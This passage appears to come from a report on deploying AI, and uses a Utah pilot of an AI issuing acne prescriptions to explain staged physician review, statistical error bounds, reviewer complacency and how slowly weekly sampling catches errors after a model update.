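Since tests before release leave so much uncertainty, the first months of use should produce evidence while people can still correct mistakes. In a Utah pilot, for example, an AI from Nolla Health has been allowed since 5 October to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

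A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. If the reviewers find no errors, they can use the zero-failure formula at each stage to estimate how high the error rate could still be.

| Patients without an error | Highest error rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
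|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | About 0.6% | 600 |

An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a skin cream if the errors are mild, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The same 500 cases would therefore not be enough evidence to add blood thinners to the list. Much of the protection here comes from the short list, because it limits the harm from any single mistake, whatever the model does.

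The accuracy of the figures also depends on the physicians noticing every error. A reviewer who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the 91st less carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Nolla could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the reviewers' queue, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

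The weekly sample will be slow to reveal a problem that affects few prescriptions. Suppose an update to the model makes 1 prescription in 200 wrong, the AI issues 1,000 a week, and a physician checks 20 of them. A wrong prescription would take ten weeks on average to turn up in the sample, and by then about 50 patients would have received one. Going back to reviewing every prescription for a while after each update would catch the problem much sooner.
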